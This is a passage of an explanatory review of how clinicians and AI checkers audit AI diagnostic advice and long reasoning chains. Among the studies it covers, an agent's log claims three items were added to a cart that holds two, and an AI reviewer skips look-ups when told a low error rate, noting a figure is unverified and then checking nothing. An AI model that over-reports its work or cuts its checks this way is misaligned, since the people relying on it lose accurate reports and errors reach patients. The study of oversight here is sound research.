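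A rough calculation shows where the 7.2 points came from. A radiologist who follows a right diagnosis gets the case right, so the share of cases that each group got right this way is GPT-4's accuracy multiplied by how often the group followed right advice. Taking the lowest rate for the step-by-step group and the highest for the other gives:

step-by-step: at least 0.80 × 90.8% = 72.6%

diagnosis only: at most 0.75 × 90.1% = 67.6%

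So at least 5 of the 7.2 points came from following correct advice. At most about 2 points could have come from cases where GPT-4 was wrong, the only cases with a wrong diagnosis to catch.

GPT-4 also got slightly more diagnoses right when it wrote out steps, 16 out of 20 against 15. The difference could easily be chance, but it gave the step-by-step group one more right answer to follow. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step group kept its lead. The lead disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the format had no significant effect. But judging by the percentages, this second comparison appears to cover only eight cases,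 and with scores this high GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them. It is therefore weak evidence either way about whether clinicians catch errors.

The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). They may have noticed the faults and agreed with the diagnosis anyway, which would have been good for the patient. The study recorded their diagnoses but didn't ask them to mark faulty steps, so it can't show whether they noticed the faults. Still, the result gives hospitals no reason to expect that doctors will reject advice because of a faulty step.

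One of the cases shows what such a fault can look like. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years developed pain in it, and scans showed a mass there and tumours in her liver and spine. GPT-4's step-by-step explanation correctly named a melanoma of the eye that had spread. One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no laboratory result. It mentions only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue.

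GPT-4's list for the same patient did not include melanoma, so a radiologist would have had to think of it unprompted. The list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer, and continued with four other conditions, each with a reason for or against. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, which might explain why radiologists so often followed the first item on a list when it was wrong.

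### Explanations of skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. An image-recognition model diagnosed photographs of skin, and participants saw either its prediction and confidence alone or the same prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a few sentences by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction, so its reasons could not have produced that prediction.

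In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma. The AI was always right on ten of them and wrong on two. Overall, its help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
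| Prediction with GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made lay people more likely to follow the AI in both situations. If p is the share of cases that the AI gets right, and the effects in the table stay constant, the average change in accuracy is:

prediction alone: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

with explanation: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

When the AI is right ten times out of twelve, these come to about 4.7 and 7.7 points, close to the measured values. On average, the explanation helped whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though it didn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong.

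When the AI was right, the advantage of GPT-4V's explanations over the heat map and the similar images was clearest where dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. When the AI was wrong, the explanations seldom invented features, but they often applied real criteria to unclear features. For example, when the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by noting that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader had no obvious reason to object.

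In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a disease from a photograph, without the patient's history, choosing from hundreds of conditions. Without AI help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with GPT-4V's explanation raised accuracy by 17.7. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the explanation may not have done any harm, but it didn't improve accuracy over the prediction alone.

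When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Xu, the paper's lead author, explains in Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

That may well be true, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and couldn't have suffered a fall of 21 points like the lay people's. Xu, Hu and colleagues recognise that the two tasks aren't comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more. But they classed people as deferential if they got no case right where the AI was wrong, and someone can fail those cases through lack of skill alone. Each physician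 had about 2.5 such cases. If a physician ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance on each, the probability of being classed as deferential would be roughly:

(1 − 0.115)^2.5 ≈ 0.74

The written explanations did help physicians in one respect. Physicians' confidence correlated much more strongly with their accuracy when they had the explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This matters on a ward because a doctor who can tell when she may be wrong can ask a colleague.

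### Seeing the AI's answer first

The same experiments varied whether participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion or saw the suggestion from the start. Everyone then had a second chance to decide, and the two groups' final diagnoses were about equally accurate.

The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI went first. Among lay people it rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, though this was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in those who saw GPT-4V's explanations. The researchers assigned the order at random, so this comparison is fairer than the one between physicians and students, but the exact size of the rise is doubtful because of the problem with how they measured deference. Xu calls the pattern a form of automation bias in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the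 study.

Xu, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that favours the opposite order. In that research, suggestions improved accuracy when they came before a physician had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both findings could be right, because a doctor who hasn't yet made up her mind is more open to advice, whether it is good or bad.

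Deciding first also takes time. For the enoxaparin injection, the pharmacist would have to look up the woman's weight, calculate her clearance and choose a dose before opening the AI's answer. She would very likely catch the wrong weight, but she would have done most of the work the AI was supposed to save her.

### Doctors with AI training

Teaching doctors how language models go wrong might help them catch more errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial of physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of such training, including practice in judging AI output critically.

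The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of them got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

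The average score was 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and for the top diagnosis alone it was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the flawed advice lowered the overall score on the other three by about 28 points.

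Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. So the loss wasn't caused by an interface that forced the advice on them.

The trial probably overstates automation bias, however, because it had no group working without AI. A physician who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice might still have scored lower than colleagues in the other group, because they received good advice and she didn't. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from following bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not prevent a large drop in scores, but without an untrained group it can't show whether training helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested, in 72 AI-trained physicians, an extra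 prompt to be careful.

### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree partly because the AI was right more often in some than in others. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the step-by-step cases and the skin model was right about as often, so following the advice more often tended to raise people's average scores. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their cases. At that error rate, the formula for lay people with written explanations gives a loss of nearly 4 points instead of a gain of 7.7. A hospital can't infer from a higher average score that its doctors have become better at catching errors.

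The format of the advice also matters. Spitzer's radiologists were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list than one presented with reasoning steps. This fits the large loss in the Pakistani trial, where the advice consisted of lists of possible diagnoses, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah. But the doctors, cases and AI models differed between the two studies, and nobody has yet given doctors the same planted errors in both formats.

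Expertise probably matters most in whether a reader catches an error. A radiologist can check a claim about a scan against the scan itself, whereas a lay person who reads that a mole is asymmetrical has to trust the AI about what that means. The reader's expertise also has to cover the particular point in dispute. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

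Lack and colleagues argue that reasons written for users persuade more than they explain, because the text sounds like an expert thinking aloud and people trust it as they would an expert. They want developers to stop offering such reasons, at least until someone shows that they help users reject wrong answers. They are right that this evidence is missing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, found that people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no real difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two similar older results. In one, visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice. In the other, physicians agreed with a diagnosis more often when they were given explanations, even though the explanations contained errors.

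Still, the evidence doesn't support a general ban on showing reasons. The radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning steps followed wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, and they may have made better use of correct ones. The case for withholding explanations is much stronger for lay people, but even then it depends on the AI's accuracy.

This is hard to answer partly because researchers have mostly measured other outcomes, such as trust. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, 24 of which reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two were mixed or found no effect.

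### How doctors check AI answers in practice

Doctors who use AI at work seem to check it mainly against other sources. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 doctors in Germany who were training to be general practitioners, nearly all of whom used AI at least once a week. Twelve said they compared its answers with guidelines or standard reference works. Nine relied on their own knowledge, six looked up the sources the AI gave, and six questioned the AI further. The strategies identified in the study did not include going through the model's reasoning step by step, although questioning the AI may bring out some of that reasoning.

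These checks work best for doctors who already know the subject. One trainee said that noticing an error takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Another turned to AI more readily in general practice because, unlike in a hospital, there was no senior physician to call. Doctors may therefore be least able to judge AI's answers when they have the most reason to ask for them. Nine of the trainees described a false sense of security, for example when the AI agreed with what they already thought. Three said that an answer had come close to swaying them strongly. Doctors can't report errors they never noticed, so the real number may be higher.

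Comparing the answer with an outside source works even when the model's reasons are unfaithful, but the doctor has to know which fact to look up. An explanation that includes "weight 80 kg" at least gives her a specific number to check against the chart.

### Short explanations and raw chains

None of these experiments showed doctors a model's raw chain of thought. The step-by-step text in the radiology study was about 190 words long, and GPT-4 wrote it because the researchers asked it to explain its diagnosis. In the paper's printed example, the diagnosis comes in the first sentence and the reasons follow, so radiologists who checked those reasons were checking a justification written too late to have shaped the diagnosis.

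A raw chain might be more useful, because it can contain the misread value or the abandoned alternative that a polished explanation leaves out, but it would also be harder to read. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians valued reasoning that showed the AI correcting itself after it found a contradiction, such as a drug that the patient's history ruled out. They distrusted long, disjointed reasoning with repeated, fruitless searches, and found it time-consuming to read. The study measured physicians' trust and did not test whether they caught errors. DeepSeek R1's chains for the exam questions it got wrong were several times as long as the explanations that Spitzer's radiologists read, and nobody in these experiments had to find one wrong weight in a text that long while other patients waited.

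## How length defeats checking

Raw chains are usually much longer than the explanations that doctors read in those experiments, although length varies a lot between models and questions. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 chains that reasoning models had written about mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning problems. The chains averaged 4,418 tokens, or about 3,300 words at roughly three English words to four tokens, and the longest had 13,246 tokens, or nearly 10,000 words. *TRACE* (2026) gives averages from 503 tokens for one of OpenAI's open models to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, cite an average of over 15,000 tokens for a small DeepSeek model on mathematics questions.

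Medical chains can be long too. DeepSeek R1's chains averaged perhaps 1,400 words on the exam questions it got wrong. In the blood cancer cases that Braitsch and colleagues used, the accumulated record of requests, results and reasoning could exceed 10,000 tokens by the last round. The most extreme example comes from mathematics, where an OpenAI model wrote "hundreds of pages" while working on a famous geometry problem in 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI published an abridged version of that chain.

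Much of this text is padding. Human annotators for He and colleagues judged 27% of the sections redundant, and about 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work achieved nothing useful. A reader can't tell which passages are safe to skip without reading them. Other such passages do correct an earlier mistake, so an error on page two may no longer matter by page five.

Not all reasoning chains are getting longer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer output tokens than almost every other model of similar ability. A shorter chain is quicker to read, but Astra can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so its chains may be shorter partly because they leave out steps that nobody can then check.

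### Minutes, false alarms and sample sizes

Some simple arithmetic shows what length does to an audit. The inputs are illustrations, not measurements.

A clinician who reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, would need about 83 minutes to read a 20,000-word chain of reasoning. AISI has tested models on reasoning of about that length.

20,000 / 240 ≈ 83 minutes

An average chain from He and colleagues' collection would take about 14 minutes to read. Neither figure includes the time to check anything, such as opening the chart to compare a weight.

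Next, suppose that a careful reader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and that a chain has 99 sound steps and one faulty one. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 0.86

On average, a reader will raise two false flags per chain. Even if she always spots the real fault, someone will have to follow up about three flags to find it. The ratio is much worse when faults are rare. If only one chain in 1,000 contains a fault, she will raise about 2,000 false flags for every real one, and she would probably stop trusting her own suspicions long before she reached it.

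A hospital safety team could read a sample of chains instead of every one. If a fault occurs in one chain in 1,000, the number of chains n that gives the team a 95% chance of meeting it at least once satisfies:

1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 3,000

This assumes the reviewers never miss the fault. If they spot it only half the time, they need about 6,000 chains. At 83 minutes each, even 3,000 chains would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

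### What people missed in an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check long records of an AI's work. The AI was Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, and none of the tasks was medical.

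In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that three items had been added to a food order and believed it, although the cart held two.

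Participants could read the full list of steps, but they found it verbose, repetitive, and hard to divide into meaningful stages. Several looked mainly at the final result, or went back to the steps only if the result seemed odd. One noticed that the agent had strayed from the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Most wanted to do something else while the agent ran, so they would have to reconstruct what had happened when they came back. A clinician who returns to a chain of reasoning after seeing another patient would have to do the same.

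The second study tested three shorter displays on tasks that the agent had already finished: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written justification of the answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements together with the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it to be wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the checklist.

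People who approved a wrong answer often explained that the process looked "reasonable". A summary of steps can look reasonable even when a step went wrong. "Looked up the ticket price" sounds sensible whether or not the agent found the right price, and "calculated kidney function" sounds sensible whether the weight was 50 kg or 80 kg. People did better with the checklist, but on wrong answers it also took them longest, about nine minutes compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect how hard those tasks were.

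In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new interface with the original. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the old one.

The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from two correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected, and that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. With the interface that produced the gain, they caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they approved a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. They approved only 11 wrong answers with each interface, so the true increase in confidence could be very small or very large.

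Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own report, so a requirement wrongly reported as met still got one. A ward display that ticked "renal dose checked" based only on the model's report would have the same flaw.

### Diagrams of long chains

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace to make the whole chain easier to navigate. The tool uses a second model to divide a DeepSeek-R1 chain into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and verifying it. It summarizes each phase and shows the phases as nested blocks or along a timeline. Readers can click through to the original text, which partly protects them against a bad summary.

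Eighteen people each examined three chains, one as raw text and one in each visual format. They understood the overall structure of the reasoning better with the diagrams. Independent coders gave the participants' summaries of the model's strategy a median of 1.5 out of 2 with the diagrams, compared with 1.0 for raw text. Participants reported less effort with the diagrams, and the difference was statistically significant for the nested blocks. One compared the raw chain to "a book without chapters", and another admitted to giving up reading such text.

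The diagrams did not save significant time. Participants may have spent time exploring an unfamiliar tool, or the clicking may have cancelled out the benefit of skimming. The diagrams also did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were too easy to leave much room for improvement. One asked how many hair clips a girl had sold over two months, and the model spent 65% of its steps checking and refining its answer.

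The study therefore shows that ReTrace helped people describe how a model had worked, which is narrower than its authors' hope that readers will move "from answer-checking to process auditing". It did not test whether people would find a wrong number planted in one of the steps, and a misread weight could go unnoticed in a block labelled "Initial Solution" as easily as in a flowchart.

### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

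In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then inserted a single wrong calculation or false premise into some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors in a mixture of sound and altered solutions.

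| Format | Preferred overall | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People who read plain steps were the best at locating a planted error and the least likely to flag a sound solution as wrong. Those who read subproblems located the error nearly as well, but flagged sound solutions almost three times as often. Those who read plans did worse on both measures.

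Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer the formats that help them less. The overall vote supports this only weakly, since plans beat plain steps by just 13 people to 11. Stronger evidence is that 31 people said plans or subproblems made them most confident in a decision, while only four said plain steps did. Participants were partly right, though, since plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect.

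Each person judged each format only once for errors, so every percentage in the last two columns is based on fewer than 50 judgements. People also saw the same problem in all six formats, and a correct version could reveal the error in a later one. The ranking could easily change in a larger study.

The biggest limitation for an auditor is that the solutions averaged only 3.79 steps. If each step independently had the same chance of causing a false alarm, the 7.7% rate for plain steps would correspond to a rate per step of:

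1 − (1 − 0.077)^(1/3.79) ≈ 0.021

That is almost exactly the 2% assumed earlier. At that rate, even with the best of the six formats, readers would raise at least one false alarm in most chains of 100 steps. At the rate for subproblems, about 6% per step, a false alarm would be nearly certain. People may read long chains differently, perhaps by skimming, which would reduce both false alarms and real catches.

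### Why people check less as the AI improves

None of these participants was checking a system that was nearly always right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical model of how long a sensible person would spend checking as errors become rarer. It assumes that if a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The checker compares the minutes spent looking with c, the minutes it would cost somebody to deal with a missed fault, and R, the minutes needed to repair one that is found in time. If q is the share of drafts with a fault, the best checking time is:

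V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below the threshold q†, the best checking time is zero. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. With those numbers:

| Drafts with a fault | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

When the AI improves from 10% faulty drafts to 1%, the checker saves more than eleven minutes per draft, but just as many faults get through because she checks less carefully. Once faults are rarer than the threshold, she stops checking and every remaining fault gets through. Her choice is reasonable, because on these numbers more checking would take more time than it saved.

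Length makes this worse by raising κ. If a fault takes 50 minutes to find in a long chain instead of five, the threshold rises to 50/590, or about 8.5%. A reader following the model would then not check a system that is wrong in 8% of cases.

The threshold can fall again in medicine, since a missed fault may do far more harm than the loss of ten hours' work. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 drafts and takes five minutes to find, checking is worthwhile if a miss is worse than losing about 84 hours of work, as a serious bleed surely would be. But the patient bears most of that harm, while the clinician has to check during her shift, so she may behave as though c were much smaller.

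She may also be wrong about q. Suppose she thinks that the AI errs ten times less often than it does, and that even this mistaken rate is above the threshold. Lijo calculates that she saves about 12 minutes per draft on the clock. Once the cost of the extra missed faults is included, she loses:

κ × (10 − 1 − ln 10) = 5 × 6.7 ≈ 33.5 minutes

Underestimating the AI by the same factor would lose her only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to be too suspicious. This suggests a plausible mechanism for automation bias, in which a run of good answers lowers the estimate of q and so shortens the check. Fifty correct answers in a row rule out only error rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic as the safety team's sample, showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 audited drafts without a failure.

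Lijo did not test any of this on people. The exact logarithmic formula holds only for the assumed detection curve, but with other curves too much trust still makes the work faster and worse, or at best leaves it unchanged. Human readers may do worse than the model predicts at very low error rates, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even while they are still looking.

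### Having a second model read everything

Another AI could read these chains instead of a person, and it would be fast enough. *TRACE* reports that a fairly small language model took about four seconds to judge each sample on a single graphics processor, and that its own, much smaller checker took about two. At four seconds each, 3,000 chains would take a little over three hours, compared with two working years for a person. Chains of 20,000 words would take longer, since those in *TRACE* averaged a few thousand tokens. Reading every chain also removes the need for sampling, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 chains would no longer be missed just because it was not in the sample.

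A fast machine reader still raises false alarms. If it also flags 2% of sound steps, 3,000 chains of 100 steps will produce about 6,000 false flags alongside three real faults, and a person has to sort them. At a minute each, that takes 100 hours. The reader helps only if most of its flags are right, or if someone can dismiss the wrong ones very quickly.

Early machine readers were far from that standard. He and colleagues asked models to name every faulty section in a long chain and scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) and recall R (the share of faults found):

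F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8%. One model built to score reasoning steps found about 30% of the faulty sections, and about 35% of the sections it flagged were actually faulty. OpenAI's early reasoning models were no better than ordinary models at finding faulty sections.

Those results date from February 2025, and training has helped since, as it did for Zheng and colleagues' medical step-checker. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic trained with rewards for judging solutions correctly and for writing criticism that helped another model improve its answer. But such critics also write long chains of reasoning, so a clinician who wants to know why one flagged a step may have a second long text to read.

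Machine checkers also share some human weaknesses. Without the patient's chart, a model has no more reason than a person to question "weight 80 kg", and both find it harder to notice a missing step than a false one. Braitsch and colleagues cite research in which language models were worse at retrieving facts from the middle of a long text and less reliable as the text grew. They suggest that this may partly explain why their models did worst in the final round. A model checking a long chain of reasoning could overlook a number on page 40 for similar reasons.

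Models are especially poor at judging their own work. In tests by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when critiquing its own reasoning chains than when critiquing those of other models. A hospital should therefore use a different model to check the reasoning, although two models trained on much the same text may still miss the same mistakes.

AI reviewers can also skip checks when they are told that the system they are checking rarely makes errors. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short business briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. The instructions set a penalty for each look-up and a much larger one for each missed error. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it missed no wrong figures. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained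 an error after review.

The reviewer was following the costs it had been given, and if the true rate had been 3%, it would have been right to skip the checks. A warning to treat the claimed record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer missed errors because it looked up too little, not because it judged poorly. Every time it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. In a separate test with a fixed number of look-ups, it caught 32% of planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A hospital could therefore require a program to compare every value in the reasoning with the patient's chart, however reliable the system has been. A program could do this easily, though it would exhaust a clinician. The check works only for steps that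 have an outside record, such as a weight or a creatinine result.

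## Finding flawed ethical assumptions in a chain

The recommendation against intensive care depends on "At her age comfort matters more than survival" just as the dose depends on the weight, but no laboratory value could confirm or refute that claim. It is an ethical assumption, meaning a premise about what matters, how much it matters or who should decide, which the recommendation needs and medical facts alone can't supply. Doctors can use medical facts to estimate how likely an 82-year-old is to survive intensive care, but deciding whether that chance is worth two weeks on a ventilator also requires a judgment about what matters.

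### Three forms of ethical assumption

An ethical assumption can be stated in a chain, implied by how the chain weighs outcomes, or implied by what it leaves out. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What an auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Treatment goals: "At her age comfort matters more than survival, so do not refer to intensive care." | The assumption itself |
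| Implied by weighing | Triage: "About a 20% chance of an emergency, so see a family doctor within two days." | A probability and a decision, but not the rule that connects them |
| Omission | Consent: a chain compares surgery and radiotherapy for a man's early prostate cancer by survival alone, then recommends surgery. | Nothing, unless the auditor already knows what should be there |

The triage example contains a hidden number. Suppose a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. Sending the patient is then the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above:

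1 / (1 + r)

At 20%, keeping the patient at home makes sense only if r is less than 4. So the chain treats a missed emergency as less than four times as bad as a wasted trip, although none of its steps contains that number. If the possible emergency is a heart attack, most doctors would put r much higher.

In the consent example, surgery and radiotherapy can offer similar survival but have different effects on continence and sexual function. The choice depends on which of these effects the man would rather risk. If the chain compares only survival, the AI has made that choice for him without considering his preference.

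### Judging an assumption when doctors disagree

An auditor can't call an assumption flawed just because she would have decided differently, since doctors often disagree about ethical dilemmas. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, on subjects such as palliative care, transplants and holding a psychiatric patient against his will. Each offers two options that physician reviewers had accepted as medically reasonable. When 25 US physicians chose between the options, neither got more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50 cases. The median level of disagreement corresponds to an 18-to-7 split.

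The auditor therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on their own values. For the stated assumption about comfort, that standard is what the patient wants, and the step fails because nobody asked her.

For triage, the hospital could decide in advance how many needless visits it will accept to avoid one missed emergency. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single ratio is right everywhere, because a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably choose different ones. But once a hospital has written down its ratio, an auditor can check whether the model follows it.

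Auditors need a list of what the chain should have covered, such as the alternative treatments, their main side effects and the patient's own preference, because an omission leaves no text to object to.

In some cases, the patient's wishes are unknown, no policy applies and doctors are evenly split. The auditor can then fairly object to a chain that presents one side as the only reasonable option, but not to the choice itself.

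### Values that show only across many cases

Yamin and colleagues recovered the hidden number in triage decisions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then found the probability threshold that best explained the model's decisions across 1,248 versions of written cases, and converted it into a ratio. The ratios varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that turned up the reasoning setting to get better answers could therefore unintentionally change how cautious its triage was.

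Yamin and colleagues began their study because ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital. Three newer models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of other patients to hospital. The researchers attribute much of the gap to priorities, because all the models they tested were good at ranking patients by urgency. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught a roughly 50% higher share of emergencies than the service had, with no more needless referrals.

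That last detail counts partly against their explanation. If the model had only changed its priorities, it should have raised more false alarms as it caught more emergencies. Yamin and colleagues accept that priorities don't explain the whole gap, and they could not test the service itself. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 64 emergencies appear to be 16 versions each of four cases.

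The recovered ratio also depends on the model's stated probabilities, which were often poorly calibrated. If a model refers every patient it rates as having at least a 20% chance of an emergency, it appears to treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if half the patients it rates at 20% actually have emergencies, it is in practice treating the two errors as equally bad.

Chandak and colleagues took a similar approach to broader values. They labelled each option in their dilemmas by whether it promoted or violated four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For example, involuntary psychiatric care promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. They then asked 12 models about each case ten times and calculated which weights on the four principles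 best explained the choices.

The models usually gave the same answer every time, even where physicians were sharply divided. Their written explanations sounded balanced and on average mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. But four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A reader of one of these explanations might see a respectful paragraph about the patient's wishes but would have no way to know that such wishes rarely decided the outcome.

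The exact weights are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the options, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The comparison with physicians was more stable, with GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 still among the models furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic hospitals, so they may not represent doctors in general, let alone patients. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. But a hospital may use the same model for everyone, so patients who dislike its priorities may not be able to switch as they could with a doctor.

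### What readers notice and miss

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice faults in moral reasoning. They took 400 everyday social situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had GPT-4V write a step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some arguments sound and planted one fault in each of the others. The fault was an omission, which removed a step the conclusion needed; a contradiction, which made one step conflict with another; or a hallucination, which added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text.

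Each of 800 US online workers saw one argument. They said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with its verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Argument | Flagged an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
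| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

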